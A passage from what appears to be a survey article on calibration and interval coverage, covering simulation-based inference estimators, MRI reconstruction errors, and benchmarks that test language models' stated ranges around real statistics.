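The experimenters tested seven algorithms: neural posterior and ratio estimation, sequential versions of both, sequential likelihood estimation, and two forms of approximate Bayesian computation. The seven benchmark problems included a toy problem, a queue, an epidemic spreading over a grid, and populations of predators and prey. Others came from physics, including one that involved inferring the masses of two merging black holes from the signals in a pair of gravitational-wave detectors. The number of training simulations ranged from 1,024 to 131,072.

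Each algorithm gave overconfident posteriors on at least one problem. The failures were worst with few simulations and especially prominent in the non-amortized methods, including the sequential ones, which are designed for small numbers of simulations. More simulations usually helped but didn't guarantee adequate coverage. Hermans and colleagues suggest that early errors in sequential methods can be reinforced in later rounds. If an early round wrongly rules out some parameter values, later rounds run few simulations there, so the network is never trained on the data that would correct the error.

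The non-amortized methods are also harder to check. An amortized network can process 5,000 new test cases without retraining, but a sequential method has to repeat its whole procedure for each one. The experiments therefore used only 300 observations per budget, and evaluating one such method still took about 2,800 days of processor time on average, compared with 200 for an amortized method. A scientist who uses a sequential method on a single observation will rarely have the computing time for this check.

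Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks consistently gave higher coverage than a typical single network, because the average also includes the differences between the networks' estimates. Suppose two networks each give a standard deviation of 0.4 kg, but one estimate is centered on 2.6 kg and the other on 3.4 kg. The average of the two distributions has a standard deviation of 0.57 kg. Averaging helps only to the extent that the estimates differ, and some of the five-network averages were still overconfident. Training each network on a different random resample of the simulations (bagging) didn't always raise coverage, possibly because each network then had fewer distinct examples to learn from.

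These problems had at most three unknown parameters, and Hermans and colleagues expected similar or worse behavior with more parameters. Newer estimators do better in many cases but still fail in some. *OneFlowSBI* (2026) reports a rank test of an estimator trained on 30,000 simulations, using 1,000 new simulations per task. Coverage was close to the stated level on most tasks. The clear exception was a version of the toy problem with 92 irrelevant noise measurements added to the data, where the posterior was overconfident.

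### Building caution into training

Since the experimenter can measure overconfidence during training, she can also train against it. One approach, called balancing, applies to the classifier used in ratio estimation. Delaunoy (2024), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, describes it as a way to favor calibrated or underconfident estimates. It adds a penalty whenever the classifier departs from the condition

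average d on matched pairs + average d on mismatched pairs = 1

Both a perfect classifier and one that always outputs 0.5 meet this condition. The second only returns the prior, so training still needs its ordinary objective. In Delaunoy's experiments, balanced algorithms were often either close to calibrated or underconfident, but this is not guaranteed. He turned to a different method for cases with very few simulations.

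Falkiewicz and colleagues build the coverage test into the training objective. For each training example, their method estimates how much of the posterior's probability lies at values less plausible than the true one. If the posterior is correct, this fraction is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The method sorts the fractions in a batch and compares them with an even spread. For example, a batch of four might give 0.05, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.95. An even spread would be 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1, so the gaps are 0.20, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05, and their mean square is 0.056. The fractions are too low, so the true values too often fall where the network assigns low probability density. Training adds a multiple of this mean square to the usual loss. A cautious version counts only the gaps that indicate overconfidence.

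On six of the earlier benchmark problems, the cautious version made ratio estimation conservative in all cases except the toy problem with the fewest simulations. It lowered the density at the true values only slightly, and training took about twice as long on a graphics processor. Results for direct posterior estimation were more mixed. Coverage was too low on the gravitational-wave problem for every number of simulations tested, though Falkiewicz and colleagues expected a heavier penalty to fix this. The version designed for exact calibration achieved it on only some of the problems.

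### Stretching or shifting the quantiles

Researchers can also correct an estimator after training. *Simulation-Based Inference with Quantile Regression* (Jia, 2024) trains a network to predict quantiles, the values that the hidden quantity falls below with a given probability. For the 90% quantile, the training loss is 0.9 for each unit by which the truth exceeds the prediction and 0.1 for each unit by which it falls short. The expected loss is lowest when the truth has exactly a 10% chance of exceeding the prediction, for the same reason that the expected interval score is best when forecasters report their actual quantiles as endpoints.

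Jia then measures coverage on new simulations. If it is too low, he keeps each median fixed and multiplies the other quantiles' distances from it by the smallest common factor that gives sufficient coverage at the 10%, 50% and 90% levels. A network that reported half the right standard deviation would need a factor of 2. About 1,000 simulations are enough for this step in most problems, because they keep the sampling error of the measured coverage below 1.6 percentage points.

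Stretching the intervals is a poor remedy when the estimates are off-center. Suppose a network's parcel estimates have the right spread but are all 1 kg too high. Stretching the interval enough to restore 95% coverage would widen it from 2.77 to 4.33 kg. Lowering every estimate by 1 kg would also restore coverage, without widening the interval. Jia tested a method like this, which shifts each quantile by its average error.

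Jia tested the two corrections on a cosmology problem, inferring the density of matter and how strongly it clumps together from simulated images. The physics of ordinary matter at small scales is uncertain, so a network trained on simulations that needed little computation was biased when tested on simulations with different physics. Stretching the posterior by a factor of 4.2 removed the overconfidence but made the intervals too wide. Shifting the quantiles gave almost exact coverage with a much narrower posterior. Both corrections required simulations with the right physics, and Jia notes that neither can fix an error absent from all the available simulations.

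### When simulations are scarce

Some simulators take too much computing time to run thousands of times. The Quijote project used over 35 million processor hours for 44,100 simulations of the universe, or roughly 800 hours each. When there are few simulations to train on, many different networks fit the training data equally well but give different estimates for new data, and a single network's output doesn't reflect those differences.

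*Low-Budget Simulation-Based Inference with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Delaunoy, de la Brassinne Bonardeaux and colleagues, 2024) accounts for uncertainty about a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, and its output averages over many possible networks. It needs a prior over the weights, usually an independent normal distribution for each one, but that choice gave miscalibrated posteriors even before the network had received any data. The researchers instead tuned the prior so that the untrained network's averaged output roughly matched the simulator's own prior. The network then starts out uninformative but close to calibrated, and its posterior narrows as it trains on more simulations.

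On the benchmark problems, this method stayed conservative with as few as about ten simulations. However, it needed more simulations than an ordinary network before its estimates concentrated on the true values. Reducing the influence of the weight prior sped up learning but sometimes brought back the overconfidence.

The experimenters also tried the method on 2,000 of the Quijote simulations, using up to 1,800 for training and 200 for testing. A single network could be overconfident when it had little training data. The Bayesian version was conservative and gave informative estimates after a few hundred simulations, but it needed the reduced prior to do so. With only 200 test cases, chance can move the measured coverage of a 95% region by about three percentage points either way, so the test could have missed a small shortfall in coverage.

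### One network for many statistical problems

Each of these estimators learns a single scientific problem. In *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?*, Ye, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained one system, TabCon, to produce intervals for new tables of data from many sources. The hidden quantity is the average outcome for a given set of inputs, such as the average recovery time of patients of a certain age on a certain dose. TabCon builds on TabPFN, a network that predicts outcomes in tables it wasn't trained on.

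The training data came from simulated processes, so the experimenters knew the true average and could calculate TabPFN's error in each case. They trained a network to predict the distribution of that error. They then trained two specialist networks, one mainly on processes where the first network's intervals were too narrow and the other mainly on those where they were too wide. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train another component to choose how to combine the three networks. The reward favored short intervals and correct coverage, and it penalized covering too little much more than covering too much.

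The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals, with their average length in parentheses.

| Method | Process types used in training | New process types | Stress test | Real inputs, simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 59% (0.92) | 68% (0.81) | 70% (0.67) | 73% (0.41) |
| TabPFN prediction interval | 98% (4.03) | 97% (2.18) | 99% (3.21) | 99.5% (2.65) |
| TabPFN with simulated future data | 94% (3.96) | 94% (2.07) | 97% (3.27) | 98% (2.41) |
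| TabCon | 95% (2.68) | 95% (1.93) | 96% (1.86) | 97% (1.07) |

The bootstrap, a standard statistical method, repeats the estimate on random resamples of the data and uses the spread of the results to set the width of an interval. Its intervals were far too narrow here. Resampling doesn't reveal a bias that every repetition shares, though Ye and colleagues suspect the main difficulty is TabPFN's highly nonlinear behavior. TabPFN's own prediction intervals were too wide for this purpose because they describe one individual's outcome, which varies even when the average is known.

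Average coverage can mislead. For simpler versions of TabCon without the reinforcement learning, it was close to 95% across all the simulated processes, but coverage was well above or below that level for several individual processes. The full system's coverage stayed above 94% on each of the ten stress-test processes. Even the most realistic test used real inputs with simulated outcomes, because nobody knows the true average behind a real data set.

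### Missing knowledge that looks like noise

Besides being overconfident, an estimator can misrepresent the source of its uncertainty. A conditional flow model is a generative network that starts from random noise and moves it step by step towards a plausible answer for a given input. Repeating this with new noise gives a spread of answers, which a user might take as the natural variability of the quantity. *Conditional Flow Models Convert Epistemic Uncertainty into Apparent Aleatoric Variance* (Sharma, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) shows that part of the spread can come from what the model has failed to learn.

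For example, two kinds of parcel might have nearly identical labels, though one always weighs 1 kg and the other always weighs 3 kg. An ordinary network that can't yet distinguish the labels predicts 2 kg for both. An undertrained flow model mixes the answers for similar inputs, so about half of its samples are near 1 kg and half near 3 kg. Its samples also average 2 kg, which is wrong by 1 kg, but they have a standard deviation of 1 kg. The weights appear random, although a model that could distinguish the labels would predict each weight exactly.

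In this example, the extra variance equals the squared error of the average. Sharma and colleagues prove a general version for an idealized model that smooths over similar inputs. Averaged over inputs,

variance of the samples ≥ true variance + squared error of the mean

Their experiments with real networks roughly followed this pattern. They varied the smoothing in three ways, including stopping training early, and the extra variance correlated with the squared error (0.85).

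This is bad for understanding a problem but fairly good for calibration. The samples spread out most where the model is least accurate, so its intervals widen where they should. Other common methods also widened their distributions, but centered them on the wrong average. In the parcel example, a normal distribution with a mean of 2 kg and a standard deviation of 1 kg has a 50% interval from 1.33 to 2.67 kg, which never contains the true weight, and a 95% interval that always does. The flow model puts its probability near 1 and 3 kg, where the true weights are.

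In experiments, coverage was approximately correct for simulated robot control, predictions of how cells respond to genetic changes and drugs, and estimates of an action's future rewards. Once the models began to overfit, fitting their training examples at the expense of new ones, coverage on new data fell below the stated level. The theorem doesn't apply to arbitrary neural networks, and Sharma and colleagues give no formal guarantee of coverage.

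It is hard to tell in practice whether more data or training would narrow a wide interval, because the flow model's output looks the same either way. Delaunoy and colleagues found something similar in balanced posterior estimators, which improved their coverage by raising the part of their uncertainty that looks like randomness. Bayesian neural networks and ensembles are better at separating randomness from missing knowledge, which shows up as disagreement between networks.

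### From the simulator to the real world

All of these coverage tests draw their data from a simulator, and most use the same one for training and testing. Hermans and colleagues state that they assume the simulator describes reality perfectly. If a simulator left out the bias of the sensor in the previous section, a well-trained network would still pass the coverage test, because the test data would lack the bias too. But given many readings from the real sensor, its estimates would be confident but wrong.

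A failed test is therefore more informative than a passed one. An estimator that is overconfident on its own simulator has a fault in its training or design, and there is no reason to expect it to do better on real data. A pass shows that the network has learned the posterior's spread correctly for data that match the simulator. It can't reveal a physical effect that the simulator leaves out, or real objects unlike anything in the prior. As with the sensor, scientists need real measurements of known objects to find those problems.

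### Images rebuilt from incomplete scans

Medical scanners pose the same problem with far more unknowns. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner measures how strongly the image contains patterns of different spatial frequencies, from broad gradients to fine stripes, and a computer converts these measurements into a picture. Collecting every measurement takes time, so researchers try to shorten scans by skipping most of them. X-ray tomography has a similar trade-off, since fewer viewing angles mean less radiation but also less information.

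An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 unknown values. A single-receiver scan that skips three quarters of the measurements leaves 16,384 equations, so the image can change in 49,152 independent ways without affecting the data. Real scanners use several receivers, which recovers some of the missing information.

Suppose the scanner measures a row of four pixels but records only the total brightness of the first two and of the last two, and gets 10 for each. The row could be 5, 5, 5, 5, or it could be 5, 5, 1, 9, with a bright spot at the end. Both fit the data, so, as with the two parcels on one scale, the measurements don't change the relative probability the prior gave the two images. A network trained mostly on smooth tissue will produce the even row, even when the spot is real. One trained on many images with spots may add a spot that isn't there. Checking the result against the measurements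 can't reveal either mistake.

*On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to locate such errors by splitting a reconstructed image into a part that the measurements determine and a part that they don't. If the true row is 5, 5, 1, 9 and the network returns 5, 5, 5, 5, the whole error lies in the undetermined part and comes from the prior. The paper's "hallucination maps" show where a method's prior has wrongly added or removed structure. Making a map requires the true image, so the maps are useful in experiments but can't be used to detect errors in a new patient's scan.

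Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020), in *On Instabilities of Deep Learning in Image Reconstruction and the Potential Costs of AI*, looked for small changes that would make reconstruction networks fail. Some barely visible disturbances to the input caused severe false patterns in the output. Reconstructions could also omit small added details, such as a tumor, and some networks did worse when they received more measurements. Because the researchers searched for the most damaging disturbances, their results show that these failures are possible but give little indication of how often they would occur in a hospital.

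*Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition that used 7,299 clinical brain scans and held back the complete data for 894 of them for evaluation. Teams reconstructed images from a quarter or an eighth of the measurements, and radiologists judged the leading entries. Although no one had tampered with the inputs, some reconstructions contained false anatomy, including a blood vessel that didn't exist and a bright line that resembled a fluid-filled cleft.

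A single reconstructed image doesn't show which details came from the prior. Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, may help because they can produce many different images from one scan. If 5% of comparable patients have a bright spot in a region that the measurements don't determine, about 5% of the reconstructions should show one. Experimenters can test this as they would any other posterior, by checking how often a pixel's true value falls within the range of the generated images. The widening that Sharma and colleagues found in flow models might make such ranges more conservative, but their experiments didn't include scans.

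Pixel-by-pixel coverage would still barely reflect the errors that matter most. A 30-pixel lesion takes up less than 0.05% of a 256 by 256 image, so a method could erase it from every reconstruction and lose less than 0.05 percentage points of coverage. A more useful test would take scans in which radiologists have already marked the lesions and compare how often each lesion appears in the generated images with how often it is really there.

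## Language models asked for ranges around real statistics

Researchers train each scientific estimator in the last section to output a posterior for one kind of problem. People ask general-purpose language models a much wider range of questions, such as what workers in a trade earn on average or what share of adults smoke. To test the answers, experimenters pick statistics they can calculate from existing data, ask a model for an estimate and a range, and count how often the range contains the calculated value. The model's only input is usually the question, which names a group and a quantity but contains no measurements, so almost everything in the answer comes from the learned prior.

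### Answers in powers of ten

Epstein and colleagues published FermiEval, the source of the GPT-4o-mini intervals described earlier, in October 2025. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model (the paper names two different versions) on 500 rough-estimation questions from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition. One question asks how many pounds of ants there are on Earth. The answer key gives only the nearest power of ten, here 10¹¹, and the models also gave their ranges in powers of ten.

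On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the answer 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level hardly changed how often the intervals contained the answer. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained 63% of the answers at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. With 500 questions, each of these figures could be off by about four points by chance. Three models that anyone can download, including one with 32 billion parameters, were also overconfident.

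Many of the misses were large. At the 99% level, the Winkler score adds 200 points for each power of ten by which a range misses the answer, and GPT-4o-mini's average score was 238. Since 36% of its ranges missed, the average miss must have been a little over three powers of ten, or a factor of more than a thousand. A few questions with extreme answers could account for much of this average, because the benchmark allows answers as large as 10¹⁰⁰.

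### The perception-tunnel hypothesis

Why would a model give much the same coverage whether someone requests 90% or 99%? Epstein and colleagues propose what they call a perception tunnel. Suppose a model has a sound distribution for the answer. On each attempt, according to the hypothesis, it works with only a slice of that distribution, which holds a share β of the probability and sits at a random position. The model then reports the range it would give if the slice were the whole distribution. A 90% interval therefore contains 90% of the slice, and its true coverage is

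coverage = level requested × β

If β is 0.65, the formula gives figures close to the ones observed.

| Level requested | Coverage if β = 0.65 | GPT-4o-mini's coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 63% |
| 95% | 62% | 59% |
| 99% | 64% | 64% |

Under this hypothesis coverage can never rise above β, whatever level the user requests.

The paper introduces the tunnel as an assumption. A simpler explanation also fits the figures: a model gives ranges of about the same width whatever confidence level is requested. Asking each question many times could distinguish the two explanations, because the ranges should move if the slice does. With β at 0.65, the lower ends of a model's 90% intervals would fall anywhere from about the 3rd to the 38th percentile of its full distribution. Epstein and colleagues prove that someone could then recover the correct lower end by collecting many of these lower ends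 and taking their 5% quantile. If the model just has a habitual width, its ranges could stay in nearly the same place, and collecting more of them wouldn't help. The paper reports no experiment of this kind.

Some indirect evidence suggests that stated ranges leave out possibilities to which the model assigns some probability. At the 99% level, ranges built from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities contained the correct answer 90% of the time, compared with 64% for the ranges it stated. But this doesn't show that the stated range comes from a randomly placed slice of those possibilities.

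### Statistics that nobody is likely to have published

Science Olympiad questions and their answers are online, so a model might have been trained on some of them. OpenEstimate, which Renda and colleagues also released in October 2025, makes this less likely by using statistics that probably appear in no document. A program takes a large dataset, picks up to three conditions at random, and averages a variable across the records that satisfy them. One example is the average weight of people over 40 who have diabetes and high cholesterol and take antidepressants. The program skips groups with too few records, and each condition has to change the average by at least 5%.

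The benchmark has 178 statistics: 74 from NHANES (a US government health survey), 61 from PitchBook (a database of company finances) and 43 from job listings on Glassdoor. Nineteen of the statistics use no filter, and a model may well have learned those from published reports. The other 159 are much harder to recall, but a model can estimate them from related facts, such as how weight varies with diabetes, which is the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. Renda and colleagues acknowledge that some answers may have leaked into training data anyway.

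Each model described its belief as a probability distribution. The experimenters compared each model's estimate with one made from a few records drawn at random from the relevant group. The table shows how often the estimate from o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, was closer to the truth.

| Data | Closer than 5 records | Closer than 30 records |
|---|---|---|
| NHANES (health) | 74% | 38% |
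| PitchBook (company finance) | 51% | 51% |
| Glassdoor (jobs) | 37% | 9% |

Renda and colleagues say a model's prior is worth about five samples, but the value clearly depends on the subject. The PitchBook figure doesn't fall with more records, probably because a few huge companies dominate the averages, so even thirty records are a poor guide.

A prior worth five records is useful when only five real records are available. Combining o4-mini's distribution with five real records gave a result closer to the truth than the records alone in about 70% of cases for each of the three datasets. With thirty health records, the advantage disappeared.

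The models were overconfident about health and company finance but underconfident about jobs, where their estimates were less accurate than estimates made from five records. They also tended to guess too high, since the truth fell in the lowest quarter of their distributions more than a quarter of the time. A model's stated uncertainty was a good guide to its error only on the health statistics. Changing the prompt, the sampling temperature (how random the model's choice of words is) or the amount of reasoning made little difference.

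### Intervals that miss more than half the time

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, including several of the most capable of late 2025. They asked 400 questions, 100 each from NHANES, Glassdoor, an international collection of health statistics and a survey of personality traits. One question was what percentage of people in Germany are extremely high in conscientiousness. For each question, the models gave a best estimate and a 95% interval. The intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings.

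Larger models did better, with size inferred from each company's product range because the companies don't publish it. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's largest model in the test, had a typical error of about 23% of the true value, compared with about 90% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus 4.5 was still far from calibrated, since its intervals contained the true value only 43% of the time, compared with 10% for Haiku 4.5.

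The experimenters also varied how much reasoning the models did before answering. Across the reasoning models as a group, more effort produced wider intervals but did not significantly improve accuracy or coverage. Results differed between individual models, and the typical error of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 71% at low effort to 39% at medium effort, with little further improvement at high effort.

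On the NHANES questions about percentages, the models' median estimate was 18%, while the median true value was 40%. Hobor and colleagues suggest that models default to low figures when they are unsure about a health statistic. As a check, they compared each estimate with a flat guess of 50%. The models were closer for 97.5% of conditions that affect fewer than one person in five, but for only 58% of those that affect more than half. The 97.5% figure is weak evidence of accuracy because, if the true share is 10%, for example, any estimate below 50% is closer than the flat guess.

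Guessing low could be a reasonable use of a prior if most conditions in health questions are rare, but a calibrated model would then have given an interval that reached high enough to include the common ones. A user also could not correct for the low guesses by raising every estimate, because models tended to guess too high on Renda and colleagues' health statistics, which include averages such as weight and cholesterol.

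Web search generally made the estimates less accurate, which is surprising because the questions were about published datasets. The experimenters gave some models a search tool for 25 questions from each dataset (the paper's methods section lists six models, but its results cover four). Models' estimates with search were closer to the truth than their earlier estimates only 40% of the time. The median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2's error fell by about half, but that comparison used only 32 questions and the difference could be due to chance.

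Hobor and colleagues conclude that search interferes with models that already have good knowledge and helps weaker ones. Their figures don't fit this well, because over the full set of questions at the same low effort, Sonnet 4.5 had a typical error of 80%, worse than GPT-5.2's 71%. Another possible explanation is that the exact statistics rarely appear online, so a search returns a published figure for a similar group and the model relies on it too heavily. The experiment was small and didn't test either explanation.

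### Putting a model's estimates to work

Overconfident estimates can still be useful if they point in the right direction. Zou and Liu (2026) tested this in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* using regression, which estimates how an outcome such as a house's price changes with each of several features while the others stay fixed. The size of each effect is called a coefficient. Coefficients estimated from only twenty houses are noisy, and a good prior can make them more stable. Zou and Liu described each dataset to a model and asked for a mean and a standard deviation for every coefficient. The next table shows how many of the resulting 95% intervals contained the coefficient estimated from the full dataset, or the true coefficient where the researchers had set it themselves.

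| Dataset | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices (partly simulated) | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Diabetes | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Breast cancer | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Coefficients drawn at random | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

Opus 4.7's intervals covered 25 of 34 coefficients, or 74%, and Flash-Lite's covered half. These totals are only a rough guide, because the sample is small and errors within a dataset aren't independent. Still, coverage differed sharply between datasets, and checking Opus 4.7 on the diabetes data would not have warned a user about its results on the breast cancer data.

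Much of the error came from estimating the wrong relationship. Large houses tend to have more rooms, so price rises with the number of rooms when nothing else is taken into account. Among houses of the same size, an extra room might add little to the price. A regression coefficient measures the second effect, but the models' estimates mostly reflected the first. On the California data, this difference accounted for nearly all of the squared error. Giving Flash-Lite the correlations between the features and telling it to hold the other features fixed didn't solve the problem.

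Repeating the question didn't help either. The average of twenty answers was no closer to the truth than a single answer, and the errors in different answers had correlations of 0.93 to 0.99, even between models made by different companies. Treating twenty such answers as independent evidence would produce a narrow interval around the same wrong value, as with the biased sensor.

The priors improved predictions in some cases, most clearly on 1,434 New York house sales from May and June 2026, which the model couldn't have seen in training. With data on twenty sales, the prior means from Flash-Lite reduced the prediction error by 5.8% compared with the best standard prior, which assumes that a feature has no effect until the data suggest otherwise. The advantage fell to 2.2% with fifty sales and disappeared with a hundred. On real California prices, the average error with the prior from Opus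 4.7 was 25% higher than with the best standard method, but a few extreme cases caused this, and the prior did best on more typical ones.

Zou and Liu then chose more datasets using a rule fixed in advance, which gave 18 new problems. With twenty data points, Flash-Lite's priors reduced the error on six problems by 2% to 7%, made little difference on eight, and increased the error on the other four by 9% to 57%. Two of those four were synthetic datasets whose descriptions didn't match how the data had been generated.

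When the researchers replaced the feature names with labels such as "feature_1", Opus 4.7 always gave every coefficient a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. At least in this setting, the model gave a neutral prior when it had no information. Its overconfidence appeared when the names were meaningful.

### Too sure on hard questions, too unsure on easy ones

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LifeEval, a test that compares a model's stated probability with a known probability on every question. A single true value can only show whether one interval was right or wrong. Each question gives an American's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at which that person will die and states the probability that the guess is within a set margin of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Two sexes, four margins and 101 starting ages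 give 808 questions.

Official US life tables supply the correct probability. For each age in the window around the guess, the researchers multiply the chance of living to that age by the chance of dying at it, and add up the results. For example, if 60% of a group live to 80 and 6% of those die before turning 81, age 80 contributes 3.6%. The tables also give the exact difficulty of each question, measured by how often the best possible guess would succeed. The plan the researchers registered before the study was to score guesses as right or wrong. They scored them by these probabilities instead, and disclosed the change.

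The best possible guesses would succeed 56.8% of the time on average, and the eleven models' guesses between 48% and 55%. Most of the models therefore gave roughly correct guesses about when people die. Their confidence was less reliable. It averaged 34% when the guess had to be within one year, but the true probability was 10%. When the guess had to be within twenty years, it averaged 81%, and the true probability was 92%.

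Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff described in people in 1977. It can arise without any separate tendency to be overconfident. If a system gives 60% confidence on every question, it will be overconfident when its true chance of being right is lower and underconfident when it is higher. Claude Haiku 3 came close to doing this, with confidence that averaged 80% and barely changed with difficulty.

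The effect also makes any single figure for overconfidence hard to interpret, because the figure depends on how many hard questions the test contains. The same may be true of stated intervals. A model whose intervals don't widen enough on unfamiliar topics will have lower coverage on a benchmark of obscure statistics than on one of everyday statistics.

The five reasoning models in the study were much better calibrated than the six others. Their average confidence was 54%, almost exactly their average chance of success, while the others averaged 67% confidence and a 53% chance of success. This doesn't contradict Hobor and colleagues' finding about reasoning effort, because they gave the same model more or less time to reason, whereas Michael and colleagues compared different models, which also differ in age, size and training.

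Another explanation for the gap is that the reasoning models had memorized the life tables. Michael and colleagues used another language model to search the written reasoning for signs of this. The search found strong evidence in about 71% of answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, half of those from OpenAI's o3, and only one of 751 from Claude Sonnet 3.7. Yet Claude's confidence of 53% was also close to its 55% chance of success, so good calibration on this test evidently doesn't require a memorized table. The hard-easy effect also remained when the researchers kept only the answers with no sign of memorization.

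### People and chatbots on the same tasks

LifeEval had no human participants, so its comparison with people depends on earlier psychology experiments. A Carnegie Mellon University study in *Memory & Cognition* tested people and chatbots directly. According to the university's own account, Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the human participants and four chatbots answered trivia questions, predicted the results of American football games and the Academy Awards, and identified hand-drawn sketches. They estimated their scores before and after each task.

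People and chatbots both tended to predict higher scores than they got. Afterwards, people lowered their estimates. Trent Cash, the lead author, gave the example of someone who predicts 18 right answers, gets 15, and then estimates 16. The chatbots didn't adjust and, if anything, became more overconfident. Google's Gemini, the extreme case, predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had got more than 14 right.

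In this study, chatbots estimated their own scores, which depends on noticing how a task went. A model could be bad at that and still give reasonable ranges for statistics such as cholesterol levels. The researchers collected their data over two years while companies updated their chatbots, so the results cover several generations of models but not the current ones. One of the researchers, Danny Oppenheimer, pointed out that a chatbot asked for the population of London would search the web and answer with justified confidence. That is probably right for a figure that many pages state, but Hobor and colleagues' search experiment suggests that the same isn't true of statistics that someone has to derive.

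### Errors in the answer keys

Errors in the tests could explain part of the low coverage. FermiEval's answer key consists of estimates, and at least one looks wrong: 10¹³ for the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. The state has an area of about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny is 19 millimetres wide, so covering it with a grid of pennies would take about 3 × 10¹⁴. The benchmark would therefore mark a correct range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ as wrong.

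If a model's 99% intervals were perfectly calibrated, errors like this would have to put about a third of the answers in the key outside them to lower its score to 65%. Errors seem to be less common than that, since 90% of the answers in the key fell within ranges built from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities. Faulty answers probably cause some of the shortfall in measured coverage, but not most of it.

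The answers to the other benchmarks come from samples, which have sampling error. If 40% of 500 survey respondents have a condition, the figure for the whole population could easily be four points higher or lower. An error of that size is far too small to explain a median estimate of 18% where the median truth is 40%. Sampling error matters more for rare traits. If 2% of 500 people have a trait, the true share could plausibly be from about 1% to 3%, so a narrow interval that contained the population's true share could still miss the survey's figure. Some of the personality questions may have this problem.

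NHANES deliberately includes extra people from some groups, and analysts normally apply weights to correct for this. Renda and colleagues' published procedure instead takes an unweighted average of the matching records. A model whose estimate matched the true national figure could therefore be marked slightly wrong, though probably not by enough to explain large errors.

### Questions that models didn't answer

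A model that skips difficult questions will seem more accurate than it is. In Hobor and colleagues' results, for example, DeepSeek-Reasoner at low effort failed to answer 89% of the questions because it used up its allowance of text on reasoning. Its typical error on the rest was 6%. At high effort it answered every question, and its typical error was 24%. Most of the other missing answers were refusals or requests for clarification, which may be sensible responses to a question the model can't answer well.

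Missing answers can't account for the low coverage, however. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave no valid answer to a quarter of the questions, but counting all of those as successes would raise its coverage only from 10% to about 32%, still far below 95%. Two models in the study answered every question, and their intervals were about as overconfident as those of the others.

### Older and smaller models

FermiEval's commercial models were small and inexpensive, and even the strongest models in OpenEstimate and LifeEval date from the first half of 2025, so their scores are not a reliable guide to current systems. Hobor and colleagues' models were newer and included larger ones, yet their coverage was lower than FermiEval's, probably mainly because of the questions. A FermiEval range that names just one power of ten allows a roughly tenfold spread of values, whereas an interval from 15% to 20% leaves far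 less room for error.

Claude Opus 4.7 is the newest model in these studies, and its intervals were tested only on Zou and Liu's 34 coefficients. Its 74% coverage is higher than the 43% that Opus 4.5 achieved on Hobor and colleagues' statistics, but the two tests are too different to show whether the newer model is better calibrated. They also don't show how well models released since mid-2026 would do. Comparisons within each study suggest that larger models and reasoning models generally give better estimates, but they give no reason to assume that an untested model's 95% intervals would have 95% coverage.

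### The best answer a model could have given

Even with a perfect answer key and the latest models, a test of this kind could not show whether a model's errors came from missing information or from poor use of the information it had. Suppose a model estimates that 18% of adults have a condition, with an interval from 13% to 23%, and the true figure is 40%. If the text it learned from gave no sign that the condition was so common, 18% was a reasonable estimate and the only mistake was the narrow interval. But the text might have contained enough information to work out a figure near 40%, and the model might have used it poorly. The measured error and coverage would be the same in both cases, but the first model needs wider intervals, while the second could become more accurate without learning anything new.

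A correction called conformal prediction brought the coverage of the intervals in FermiEval and in Hobor and colleagues' study close to the requested level, mainly by making the intervals wider. But a wide interval with the right coverage could still reflect little of what the model learned in training.

To tell these cases apart, an evaluator would need to know the correct posterior given everything in the model's training data. Nobody outside the companies has the full data for the commercial models, and the calculation would be impractical even with it. The comparison with five records shows how useful an estimate is, but not how good it could have been. LifeEval comes closest to showing that, because the life tables limit the average chance of success to 56.8%. But that limit applies to someone who has the tables, and a model that learned only scattered facts about life expectancy might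 have a lower one. An experimenter can calculate the best possible answer only by controlling all the relevant evidence, which requires an invented world that the model could not have learned about in training.

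## Language models tested in simulated worlds

A computer program can provide an invented world of this kind. The experimenter decides how some quantities affect others, generates data from those rules, and shows a language model only part of the result. She therefore knows every hidden value, as with the scientific simulators described earlier. The estimators in those earlier tests had trained on many simulations from the same program used to test them, whereas a general-purpose language model has to work out how to analyze the data.

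### A story, a table and an unmeasured cause

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested twelve language models on questions about cause and effect. For each test scene, a program draws a causal graph, a diagram of which quantities directly affect which others. It then gives each link a formula and generates a table of data. A language model writes a story that fits the graph. The model under test receives the story and the table, but not the graph or the formulas.

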